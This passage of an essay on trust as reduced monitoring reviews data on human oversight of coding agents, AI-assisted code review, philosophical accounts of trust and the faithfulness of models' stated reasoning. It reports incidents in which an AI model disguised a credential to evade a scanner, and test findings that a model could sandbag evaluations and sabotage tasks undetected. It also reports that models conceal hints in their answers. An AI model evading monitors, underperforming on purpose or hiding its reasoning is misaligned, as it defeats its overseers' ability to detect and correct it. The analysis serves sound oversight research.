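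Many interruptions are not checks. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had received enough help to carry on alone. Even a correction may fall outside the measure, which counts only the monitoring that the overseer planned at the start.

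Anthropic points out other explanations for both trends. The product required manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding a setting they had always wanted. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start, so their habits may not reliably predict how an average user will behave later.

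Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, which reach its models through a programming interface, show that less checking need not mean more trust. A person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. (Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.) If less checking meant more trust, people would trust an agent more to write a compiler than to change one line. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, so checking takes more effort. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users.

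How much a user checks also depends on what she could lose. She may reasonably leave an agent alone if she can undo what it does, and only 0.8% of the actions in this data appeared to be irreversible.

Intervention counts are also hard to interpret because they depend on the agent's mistakes as well as on the overseer's attention. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have watched less closely, but fewer mistakes would have given them fewer reasons to intervene even if they had watched just as closely.

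### Twice as much code to review

Inside a company, the work one person produces is work another person has to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The firm officially measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

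The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

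The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about 50%.

Reviewers do not seem to have singled out AI-written code for lighter treatment, as they might have if the firm had come to trust it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that people were no less likely to review those labelled as AI-written than the others. After the target was announced, the AI-written ones also drew about 9% more human comments.

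Scarce time is a better explanation. A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and the extra work went into approvals without comment. The slowest tenth of pull requests reviewed with comments took more than 73 hours to complete in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. Management also contributed by setting the target and, late in the period, having some pull requests approved automatically.

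Whether the firm monitored less depends on what one counts. Its developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, so the number with a commented human review rose by roughly two thirds, even though the share of pull requests with one nearly halved. The anti-monitoring measure applies to one task at a time, so it would show a decline, although the total hours the firm spent on review might have been higher than ever.

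None of these figures measures how carefully anyone read the code. An approval without comment may follow an hour of study or a few seconds of scrolling, and He and colleagues could not observe which. Comments are at best a rough sign of depth, since a reviewer can comment on a variable's name and miss a bug nearby.

The outcomes are also inconclusive. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such figures miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality once the review that decides what gets merged has become more lenient.

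Suppose 10% of changes were faulty at first and reviewers caught half of them, so 5% of all changes went live with a fault. If agents later made faults in only 6% of changes and reviewers caught one in six, 5% would still go live with a fault. Outcomes can therefore stay stable even when d falls a lot. The firm was also an unusually favourable setting for AI, with no limits on its use, and developers were not randomly assigned to use it.

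Other studies of code review give conflicting signals. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents merged faster on average than those from people, which suggests less scrutiny, but those from four of the five drew more comments, which suggests more. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI received no explicit review before open-source projects closed them. Those from developers with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. If less scrutiny meant more trust, projects would trust these developers more than their own core members, but these developers may have taken on smaller jobs.

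*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows how a gap in review rates can arise from the mix of contributors. Across 224 organisations, the share of pull requests that another person reviewed was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. The gap vanishes when the results are weighted by contributor.

For example, suppose one contributor uses AI for 90 of 100 pull requests, and colleagues review 60% of his. Another uses AI for 10 of 100, and colleagues review 90% of hers. Overall, colleagues review 63% of the AI-assisted pull requests and 87% of the others, even though they review each contributor's AI-assisted and unassisted pull requests at the same rate.

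### Pausing a model and restoring access

An organisation can also change its oversight abruptly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a new model, built to work alone for very long periods, that staff used with limited access and under monitoring. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, including getting round restrictions on what it could reach. In one case, an automated scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token, a credential that gives access to a system. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when its code ran, to avoid detection.

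OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long stretches of work. It also built a monitor that examines the whole session instead of one action at a time, and can pause the model and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

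On Gambetta's definition, OpenAI's trust fell if the incidents lowered its estimate of how well the model would behave, and recovered to the extent that retraining raised that estimate. Restoring access does not show how far trust recovered. Suppose a session is worth $1,000 when it goes well, a failure costs $20,000, and 10% of sessions fail. The expected value is $900 − $2,000 = −$1,100, so a pause makes sense. If retraining halved the failure rate, the value would still be −$50. But if a monitor costing $50 per session caught and repaired 80% of failures, the value would be $980 − $400 − $50 = $530 without retraining. OpenAI could then sensibly restore access to a model it considered no more reliable than before.

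With these numbers, Loi and colleagues' formula gives no level of trust for the model before or after retraining, because the unmonitored stakes are negative both times. If the stakes were positive, the axioms would imply opposite changes in trust, since the new monitor increases monitoring and the retraining increases perceived reliability. New tools and limits on access also change the context, so the two levels would not be comparable under their rule.

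The inspection game explains why a check on single actions might fail, since an agent's behaviour can depend on what the overseer checks. But the game assumes that an inspection always detects shirking, whereas this model found a way to make a check less effective. An agent's actions can therefore lower d, even if the overseer is as careful as ever.

The closest match among the strategies for repeated games is to stop using a product after finding it unsafe. In Bashir and colleagues' model, a user who does this has no reason to return, but OpenAI was both overseer and developer, so it could retrain its AI model and try again. The threshold truster would then check everything until the retrained model had built up a new record.

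Research on appropriate reliance raises the separate question of whether OpenAI should have allowed the original use. The incidents do not show that allowing it was wrong. If earlier tests gave no sign of the behaviour, limited use under supervision may have been a sound decision that turned out badly.

OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the new safeguards cautious, and has since tuned them to interrupt users less often when nothing is wrong. Fewer false alarms take up less of users' time, so the anti-monitoring measure would show a rise in trust, as it did when Claire's monitoring became cheaper.

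## Reasons for trusting someone

Suppose two engineers, Dana and Ruth, hire the same contractor to rewrite their invoice code. Each would gain $200 if the code worked and lose $300 if it didn't. Before reading the code, each has a confidence of 0.7 in it. Each expects this to rise steadily to 0.9 as she reads, and plans to spend $60 on reading all of it. With q = 2, the formula from Loi and colleagues gives both of them a trust of about 0.60. But Dana expects good work because she thinks the contractor wants to do right by her, while Ruth expects it because he is afraid of losing her business.

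Many people would say that Dana trusts him and that Ruth merely has power over him. If they are right, trust depends on something besides confidence, monitoring, gain and possible loss. There are four main arguments for this view, and they disagree about what else trust depends on.

### Betrayal and disappointment

One argument builds on Hawley's contrast between betrayal and disappointment.

1. When someone we trust lets us down, it is fitting to feel betrayed.
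2. When someone fails to do what we merely predicted, it is fitting to feel only disappointed.
3. Two overseers can make the same prediction about someone, although only one of them could fittingly feel betrayed by him.

So overseers with the same numbers can differ in trust. The third premise depends on what makes betrayal fitting, which philosophers disagree about. For Baier it is reliance on goodwill, so the contractor could betray Dana but not Ruth. Richard Holton objected that a confidence trickster also relies on his victims' goodwill but does not trust them. Keren explains Holton's own account in *Trust and Belief* (2014): we trust people when we rely on them while taking "the participant's stance", which includes being ready to resent it if they let us down. Either engineer could take that stance towards the contractor.

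Hawley thinks the contractor's motives are irrelevant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she defines trusting someone to do something as believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The contractor signed the same contract with both engineers, so both can trust him.

Hawley's account supports the third premise in a different case. Suppose Ruth uses invoice code that a programmer publishes for free. He wants it to work for everyone who uses it but has promised nothing. Ruth's numbers could be the same as Dana's, but if their code were faulty, only Dana would have grounds to feel betrayed.

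Loi and colleagues could answer that betrayal shows whether someone trusts, while their formula measures how much. But they hold that all reliance with positive stakes involves some trust, so they have to say that Ruth trusts the programmer, which Hawley would deny.

### What people expect from an AI system

If trust requires goodwill or commitment, it may be impossible to trust an AI system, as Hatherley argued about medical AI. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that we can make sense of trust in medical AI if we do not assume from the start that trust is a relation between people. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, sides with the sceptics, arguing that trust has a specific function that is absent between people and AI. *Intentional machines* defends a notion of trust in medical AI and separates the claim that we cannot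 trust AI from the claim that it would be dangerous to do so.

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tries to avoid this dispute by asking what people expect when they rely on an AI system. They expect reliance to be appropriate, which here means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. They also expect it to be efficient, so that it does not waste time and effort, and calibrated, meaning that people rely on the system because of what it can actually do.

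The main example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to help decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Like his colleagues, Bob follows the system's correct answers and rejects its mistakes. But he keeps consulting the documentation, interrupts other doctors to ask for second opinions, and has had a data engineer build him a special interface. His reliance is as appropriate as his colleagues' but less efficient, and Ferrario treats trust as a measure of this efficiency. Bob's trust will rise if he monitors the system less or becomes more confident in it. His hospital requires some checks, so he can't stop monitoring entirely, but his confidence can still grow.

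On this account, two overseers with the same numbers have the same trust by definition. Ferrario accepts that motives help explain how and why people trust, but denies that they are part of trust itself. So the betrayal argument does not apply to Bob, because his trust in the system does not depend on whether it could betray him.

Reasons still matter in this account, however, because they affect calibration. Suppose two doctors are equally confident in the system and check it equally little. One has studied its error rates on patients like hers, and the other likes how confident it sounds. On this account, they trust the system equally, but only the first doctor's reliance is calibrated. Treating this as a difference in calibration rather than trust has a practical advantage, because researchers can test calibration by changing what a system can do and observing whether people rely on it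 differently.

Irlenbusch's survey of economic experiments, *Human Trust in AI* (2026), also concludes that trust in AI is best understood as calibrated reliance. Ferrario concedes that some scholars will always model trust in AI on trust between people, and that the quantitative measure still lacks systematic tests.

This reply works for AI systems but not for the people responsible for them. If a company promised that its coding agent would never touch customer records, and the agent deleted them, the engineer could reasonably feel betrayed by the company. The reply also doesn't work for human contractors, whom the anti-monitoring model is meant to cover too.

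### Reasons that rule out precautions

Keren argues that trust involves what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a preemptive reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, an order gives a soldier a reason to do as he is told, and also a reason not to decide by weighing the pros and cons himself. In Keren's view, trusting someone gives us a similar reason not to take precautions against them.

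1. Someone who trusts sees the other person's trustworthiness as a reason not to act on reasons for precaution.
2. Someone who weighs costs takes every reason for precaution into account, and skips a precaution only when other reasons outweigh it.
3. These two people can have the same confidence, monitoring, gain and possible loss.

So only one of them trusts, although their numbers are the same.

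Keren supports the first premise with the example of a shop owner who leaves a new employee alone with a lot of money in the till. If she turns on a security camera as a precaution, she does not really trust him, even if she believes he is honest. If she turns it on only to make a training film, she shows no lack of trust. If she is so nervous about him that she forgets to turn it on, her failure to watch him has nothing to do with trust.

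The anti-monitoring model can handle some of these cases. It counts only behaviour meant to check or correct the work, so the training film is not monitoring. It also uses the planned cost, so an owner who planned to use the camera but forgot does not count as trusting more. But suppose one owner leaves the camera off because she trusts the employee, and another because it would cost $30 to run and save her an average of $29 in thefts. Both plan no monitoring, so the model gives them the same level of trust if their other numbers match.

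If the cost of running the camera fell slightly, to $28, the second owner would turn it on, while the first would not reconsider. Keren uses this feature of trust to explain why it resists contrary evidence. A parent who hears her child crying, for example, may say that the babysitter is trustworthy and that there is no need to think about it. The same feature explains why too much reflection can damage trust, since going over the evidence again is itself a precaution. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots.

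A simple rule can produce the same behaviour without any special kind of reason. For example, an engineer who follows a threshold strategy checks an agent much less once it has a good record, and reconsiders only if a fault comes to light. She will therefore ignore small changes in cost, as the trusting shop owner does. She can even justify ignoring them if repeating the calculation every week would take $5 of her time and improve her decisions by only $1.

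Keren gives a related justification for taking someone's word. When we trust a speaker who knows more than we do, our beliefs depend less on our own evidence and more on hers, which is better. Suppose an expert is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A client who overrules her on 10 of them, rightly in 2 cases and wrongly in 8, will be right on only 89, so he would have done better to disregard his own opinion.

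Whether matching the behaviour is enough depends on what the model is for. The rule may be all a researcher needs to predict how often the engineer will check next week. But two people can follow the same rule for different reasons, and those reasons affect what would make them start checking again.

Keren describes a captain who orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts Private Smith. The order gives the sergeant a preemptive reason not to take precautions, so he acts as if he trusts Smith without trusting him, because the reason comes from the captain's authority and not from anything the sergeant believes about Smith. Similarly, one engineer may stop reading an agent's code because of the agent's record, and another because her manager told her to. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the first engineer has a reason to start reading again, since the record belongs to the old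 model, while the second will wait for her manager to change the instruction.

A defender of the rule could add conditions, such as "start again if the model changes" or "start again if the manager says so". With enough conditions, the rule would distinguish the two engineers, but only because the conditions would represent their reasons.

The same idea explains why two people cannot knowingly take each other's word on the same question. In Keren's example, two doctors can each examine a patient and then compare diagnoses, and if they agree, both have more evidence. But if each just accepts what the other believes, neither belief has any support. Similarly, in code review, two reviewers who each independently catch 80% of faults will catch 96% between them, but they will catch none if each approves the code because she trusts the other to have read it.

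### Not checking for the wrong reasons

An overseer may also leave an agent alone for reasons that do the agent no credit.

1. An overseer may plan no monitoring because someone has threatened her, or because supervising the agent would not help.
2. Neither reason suggests that the agent is trustworthy.
3. The formula uses the amount of planned monitoring, but not the reason for it.

It can therefore assign high trust to an overseer who thinks poorly of the agent, or raise her trust when her opinion has not changed. Suppose someone threatens to harm Ruth if she reads the contractor's code. Her planned monitoring drops from $60 to nothing, and her trust rises from 0.60 to 1, although she thinks no better of him.

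Loi and colleagues concede that such a threat would not make the contractor seem more trustworthy. They explain that Ruth's reason for not monitoring is to avoid harm, a goal of her own that is separate from the one she shares with him. They think the benefits of monitoring less can be a reason for trust if they are connected with the shared goal. They reject the stricter view of the philosopher Benjamin McMyler, who holds that people cannot decide to trust at will, any more than they can decide what to believe, and that money and good consequences are the wrong kind of reason, just as threats are.

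The example of someone who takes in corrections so badly that supervising him is pointless raises another problem for the formula. Suppose an overseer gives such a person simple tasks, each with a gain of $20 and a possible loss of $20. Her confidence is 0.8 however much she monitors, so she spends nothing on monitoring and the formula gives a trust of 1. He then learns to use feedback. Her confidence without monitoring is still 0.8, but $3 of monitoring would now raise it steadily to 0.98. That would increase the expected value from $12 to $19.20, so she starts to monitor him. With q = 2, her trust falls to about 0.84, although he has become a better worker and is no worse in any respect.

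Loi and colleagues conclude that not everything that makes it economical to monitor someone less makes him trustworthy. A definition in terms of reasons would have to pick out the reasons that make it fitting not to monitor him, such as his conscientiousness. They describe these as "silencing rather than outweighing reasons for monitoring", which is close to Keren's view. But they do not define trustworthiness this way, because they doubt anyone can say which reasons are fitting without already using the idea of trust. They also want the measure to allow for high trust where close monitoring is not feasible.

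Their position is consistent, since they set out to measure trust and not trustworthiness. But a high level of trust does not show that an overseer has good grounds for leaving an agent alone. To judge that, she would need to know why she planned so little monitoring. Ferrario's calibration condition raises a similar question about AI systems, since someone who leaves a system unchecked because of a threat is not responding to what the system can do.

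### Competence, willingness and circumstances

The objection that Castelfranchi and Falcone raise against Gambetta's definition can be set out in the same way.

1. An overseer's confidence depends on several beliefs about the agent and the circumstances.
2. Different combinations of these beliefs can produce the same confidence.
3. These combinations call for different remedies, and sometimes for different decisions about whether to delegate.

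So two overseers with the same p can have attitudes that differ in ways that matter in practice. Castelfranchi and Falcone do not reject numbers altogether. They calculate a degree of trust as a product:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

The three factors are the strengths of the beliefs that circumstances will allow the agent to do the task, that the agent is able to do it, and that the agent will do it. The third factor, willingness, is the product of the strengths of two other beliefs, that the agent intends to do the task and that it will not give up or change its mind.

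Suppose circumstances are ideal, so opportunity is 1. One contractor has an ability of 0.7 and a willingness of 0.9, and another has an ability of 0.9 and a willingness of 0.7. The product of ability, willingness and opportunity is 0.63 for both. Training that raised the first contractor's ability to 0.9 would raise his product to 0.81. Training the second contractor to perfect ability would raise his product only to 0.70, so the engineer would do better to work on that contractor's motivation. If a third contractor had an ability of 0.9 and a willingness of 1, but the payment system he needed was available only 70% of the time, his product would also be 0.63. The engineer would then have to fix the payment system.

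Castelfranchi and Falcone focus mostly on this contrast between the agent and the circumstances. Someone might say, "I completely trust him but he cannot succeed", or might think a task is easy but not trust the person enough to give it to him. The chance of success may be the same in both cases, yet some people would delegate in one and not the other. The two kinds of belief can also compensate for each other, so an overseer can accept a less safe environment if she strongly trusts the agent, or use an agent she trusts less if the environment is safe.

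Multiplying the beliefs is valid only if they are independent, which they may not be. An able but unwilling agent may use its ability to hide what it has done. Reading the code would then raise the engineer's confidence less than if she doubted only the agent's arithmetic. The anti-monitoring model can represent this difference, because it uses her confidence at every level of monitoring, and the two doubts produce different functions p(m). But it leaves out remedies other than monitoring, such as training the contractor or repairing the payment system.

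Logics of trust keep the beliefs separate. Herzig, in *A minimal logic of trust*, turns Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory into a formal definition. An overseer trusts an agent to perform an action for the sake of a goal if all of these are true:

- She has the goal.
- She believes that the agent will achieve the goal by performing the action, whatever anyone else attempts.
- She believes that the agent is able to perform the action.
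- She believes that the agent will perform it.

The logic describes the world as a set of statements, each true or false. An agent changes whether a statement is true if it controls the statement and attempts to change it. An action consists of two lists, one of statements to change and one of statements to leave as they are. The agent is able to perform the action if it controls every statement on both lists. It is willing if it attempts to change everything on the first list and nothing on the second. Willingness depends on what an agent attempts, so the definition can apply to a program without any assumption about its feelings.

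Suppose the engineer wants the coding agent to correct a tax rate without altering any customer records. "The tax rate is correct" belongs on the first list and "the records are unaltered" on the second. She lacks the belief about ability if she thinks the agent cannot correct the rate, and the belief about willingness if she thinks it would also alter the records.

One consequence is that if she locks the agent out of the records, it no longer controls them, so she cannot trust it to leave them alone. This fits the way people talk about trust, though it may look like a flaw. Ferrario quotes a similar remark from Holton, who says that relying on a person to stay somewhere means expecting them to stay because they are motivated to, not just because they have no choice.

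Herzig also separates distrust from mistrust. An engineer distrusts the agent if she believes that it could achieve her goal but will not, and she will tend to avoid using it. She mistrusts it if she does not believe that all the conditions for trust are met. Herzig describes mistrust as a lack of information, which leads people to look for more. But the formal definition also covers an engineer who is certain that the agent is incompetent and so has no need to look for more information. The logic could separate these two cases with a further definition.

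The drawback of this precision is that the logic has no degrees of belief. An engineer who thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent can do the task neither believes nor disbelieves that it can. She can avoid both problems by giving each belief its own probability and combining them only when she has to decide whether to delegate. The composition argument is therefore a good reason to represent trust with more than one number, but it does not show that numbers are the wrong way to represent it.

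### Trusting someone to make them trustworthy

In all these arguments, the overseer first judges how someone is likely to behave and then decides how far to trust them. But people sometimes trust someone in order to change how they behave, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. The usual example is parents who leave their teenage daughter in charge of the house, although she has let them down before, because they hope being trusted will make her more responsible.

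Suppose the daughter has a 90% chance of looking after the house well if she thinks her parents expect her to succeed, and a 30% chance if she thinks they expect her to fail. Parents who are 90% confident and show it will be right about her chances, and so will parents who are 30% confident and show it. They cannot work out which estimate to adopt from her past behaviour, because p depends on the trust they show her.

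The anti-monitoring model cannot represent this, because its functions for p(m) require confidence to keep rising with monitoring unless it reaches certainty. But if the parents telephoned every hour, the daughter might conclude that they expected her to fail, and her chance of success would fall.

The model also requires positive stakes. Suppose a good weekend is worth $200 to the parents, a bad one costs them $600, and her chance of success is 0.6 even if they show confidence in her. The expected value is 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 600 = −$120. They might still leave her in charge because the experience could make her more reliable next year. This would not count as trust in the model, because G does not include benefits that come from giving her the responsibility, however the weekend goes.

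Philosophers disagree about whether the parents really trust their daughter. Holton thinks that people can decide to trust someone without believing that the person will succeed, as long as they do not believe that the person will fail. Pamela Hieronymi treats trust as a kind of belief, so on her view, the more the parents doubt their daughter, the less they trust her. Keren also thinks that trust requires belief. He suggests that the parents may already believe, to some degree, that their daughter is well-meaning and will respond to their trust, in which case they think she is somewhat trustworthy. If they have grave doubts, they may only be acting as if they trusted her.

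To test this, Keren describes Anne, whose husband wants her to trust his mother. Anne would like to, for his sake, but she seriously doubts his mother's goodwill and whether his mother could ever change. It seems that Anne can act as if she trusted her mother-in-law, but cannot trust her until some of those doubts have gone.

The example shows that wanting to trust someone is not enough. It is weaker evidence about the parents, because Anne does not expect her trust to change anything, while the parents hope that theirs will. Their hope depends on what they think of their daughter. If they believe she will probably live up to their trust, that is a belief about how she will behave, even though it is partly about the effect of their own decision.

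Castelfranchi and Falcone make a similar point against economists who define trust as giving someone a selfish reason to let us down. They suggest that trusting a person can also give them a reason not to disappoint us, or a chance to show what they can do. Falk and Kosfeld's finding that control can backfire fits this, although later experiments found a weaker effect.

A coding agent may not respond to trust as the daughter might. If the agent's work is the same whatever an engineer thinks of it, she can estimate p first and then decide how much to check. If it works carefully only when it expects a check, showing trust by telling it that nobody will read the code would lower p.

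## Reasons given by the supervised agent

The contractor can explain to the engineer why his code is right, prove that it is, object to what she asked for, or justify the result to the customers who receive the invoices. A coding agent can produce text that looks like any of these. None of the models of monitoring has a separate variable for such reasons, and only some of these reasons fit easily into the existing variables.

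### An explanation as evidence

Suppose the engineer's confidence in a piece of work is 0.9 before she reviews the agent's explanation of it. Explanations of correct work pass her review 95% of the time, and explanations of faulty work pass 60% of the time. In 1,000 such tasks, she will pass 855 explanations of correct work and 60 of faulty work, so her confidence after a pass should be 855/915, or about 0.93. If an explanation fails, her confidence should drop to 45/85, or about 0.53.

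If working code is worth $200 and a fault costs $600, she should deploy only when her confidence is above 0.75. Deploying everything without reading the explanations is worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 600 = $120 per task. Deploying only the work whose explanation passes is worth 0.855 × 200 − 0.06 × 600 = $135. The explanations are worth the $15 difference, minus the cost of her time reading them. The whole gain comes from the explanations that fail, because when one passes she deploys the work, as she would have done without reading it.

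If explanations of faulty work also passed 95% of the time, a pass would leave her confidence unchanged at 0.9. An explanation is evidence that the work is correct only to the extent that an explanation of faulty work would be less likely to pass.

The models can represent all this as a change in p, provided the overseer knows roughly how often a bad explanation gets past her.

### Whether the stated reasoning drove the answer

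An explanation can be a good argument for an answer even if it played no part in producing that answer. Mathematicians often guess a theorem first and find the proof later. If the engineer only wants to know whether this code is right, she can judge the argument on its merits. But if she wants to predict what the agent will do on the next task, or find out whether it took a forbidden shortcut, she needs its stated reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the agent to its answer.

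Researchers often test faithfulness by giving a model a question along with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the hint leads the model to switch to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), an Anthropic study from 2025 tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some types of hint.

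These models refer to the hint far more often in the long chain of thought they write before answering than in the answer itself. A keyword search across 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, found references to the hint in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an even wider gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. An engineer who reads only an agent's final summary could therefore miss most of these admissions.

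The exact percentages are not very reliable. In *Lie to Me*, one way of classifying the reasoning gave an overall faithfulness rate of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%. A keyword search can't distinguish between mentioning a hint and acknowledging reliance on it.

Other results are more encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly more likely to mention the cues that influenced them than models that do not reason at length. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and others suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning that no longer affects the answer. If this is right, an overseer can learn more from an agent's reasoning on hard tasks than on easy ones.

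Faithfulness can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model has lower "monitorability" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying model card, which calls the decrease "substantial". When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

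OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra better aligned overall, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. (The flags come from monitoring too, so a model that is harder to monitor might receive fewer of them for that reason alone.)

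In terms of the checking rule, Astra's p may have risen while d fell. Suppose one model misbehaves on 2% of tasks and a monitor catches 80% of these cases, so misbehaviour goes undetected on 0.4% of tasks. If a successor misbehaves on 1% of tasks but the monitor catches only half of these cases, undetected misbehaviour rises to 0.5% of tasks, even though the successor misbehaves half as often.

### Convincing explanations and correct ones

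People may also accept an explanation because it is convincing rather than correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

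Recent experiments on AI persuasion suggest why people have trouble here. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions with either an AI system or a human persuader, and measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

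The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length at human speed, the number fell to about 12, and their advantage over the debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

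If the engineer were as bad as these listeners at telling true claims from false ones, an explanation would pass her review about equally often whether or not the work was right. She should then ignore it, but she may not know this. Suppose reading the code costs her $30 and catches two thirds of faults. At a confidence of 0.9, reading saves her 0.1 × 2/3 × $600 = $40 on average, so she should do it. If a persuasive but uninformative explanation raises her confidence to 0.93, she will think that reading saves only $28 and skip it, which loses her about $10 on average.

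Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations about policy between strangers, whereas an engineer can run an agent's code instead of relying on what the agent says about it. But the researchers do mention that misaligned AI systems could persuade the people who audit them.

There is also a more general reason to expect that convincing explanations will not always be correct. Faulkner (2012) argues in *Replies* that a listener's basic interest is in learning the truth, while a speaker's is in being believed, because that gives the speaker influence. Speakers who value sincerity say only what is true, but nothing in the basic situation forces them to. Training can create the same problem in a model that has no interest in influence. If training rewards explanations that people accept, and people cannot tell which ones are accurate, it will favour the convincing ones.

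### Explanations as a form of monitoring

Reading an agent's explanation before accepting its work counts as monitoring under Loi and colleagues' definition, because it takes time and is meant to find faults. An engineer who plans to read an explanation of every change therefore trusts the agent less than an engineer who has the same opinion of the agent but plans to read none. This seems to contradict the common claim that explanations increase people's trust in AI.

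Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, try to reconcile the two. They argue that explainability fosters trust only if it helps to justify the belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads people to rely on the system without monitoring it. For example, the engineer might study 50 explanations, conclude that the agent applies the tax rules properly, and stop reading them. In that case, the explanations have increased her trust. If she has to keep reading them to catch mistakes, they may improve her decisions, but they have not increased her trust.

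Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations increase trust among the people who use an AI system directly, but they think explanations can increase the public's trust in the user and the system together. For example, a patient may have more trust in a doctor who uses a diagnostic system if the doctor can examine the system's reasons and overrule it. The patient's trust in the doctor and the system together then depends partly on the doctor not trusting the system completely.

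This account depends heavily on faithfulness. The engineer who stops reading after 50 explanations is using them to predict how the agent will handle the next thousand tasks. Good arguments that had nothing to do with how the agent reached its answers could have helped her judge its work on those 50 tasks, but they would be a poor basis for leaving the agent unsupervised.

### Proofs that need no trust in their author

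A reader who can check every step of a proof does not need to rely on its author, unlike a reader of an ordinary explanation. Suppose a correct proof always passes a mechanical check, and a wrong one passes once in 10,000 times. After a pass, the engineer's confidence is about 0.99999 if she thinks the author is right 90% of the time, and still about 0.999 if she thinks he is right only 10% of the time. With the explanations she reviewed earlier, a pass in the second case would raise her confidence only from 0.10 to 0.15.

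On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument.

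For the other results, readers had to check the argument themselves or trust OpenAI. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, because a sign error in one undermined a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without a Lean proof.

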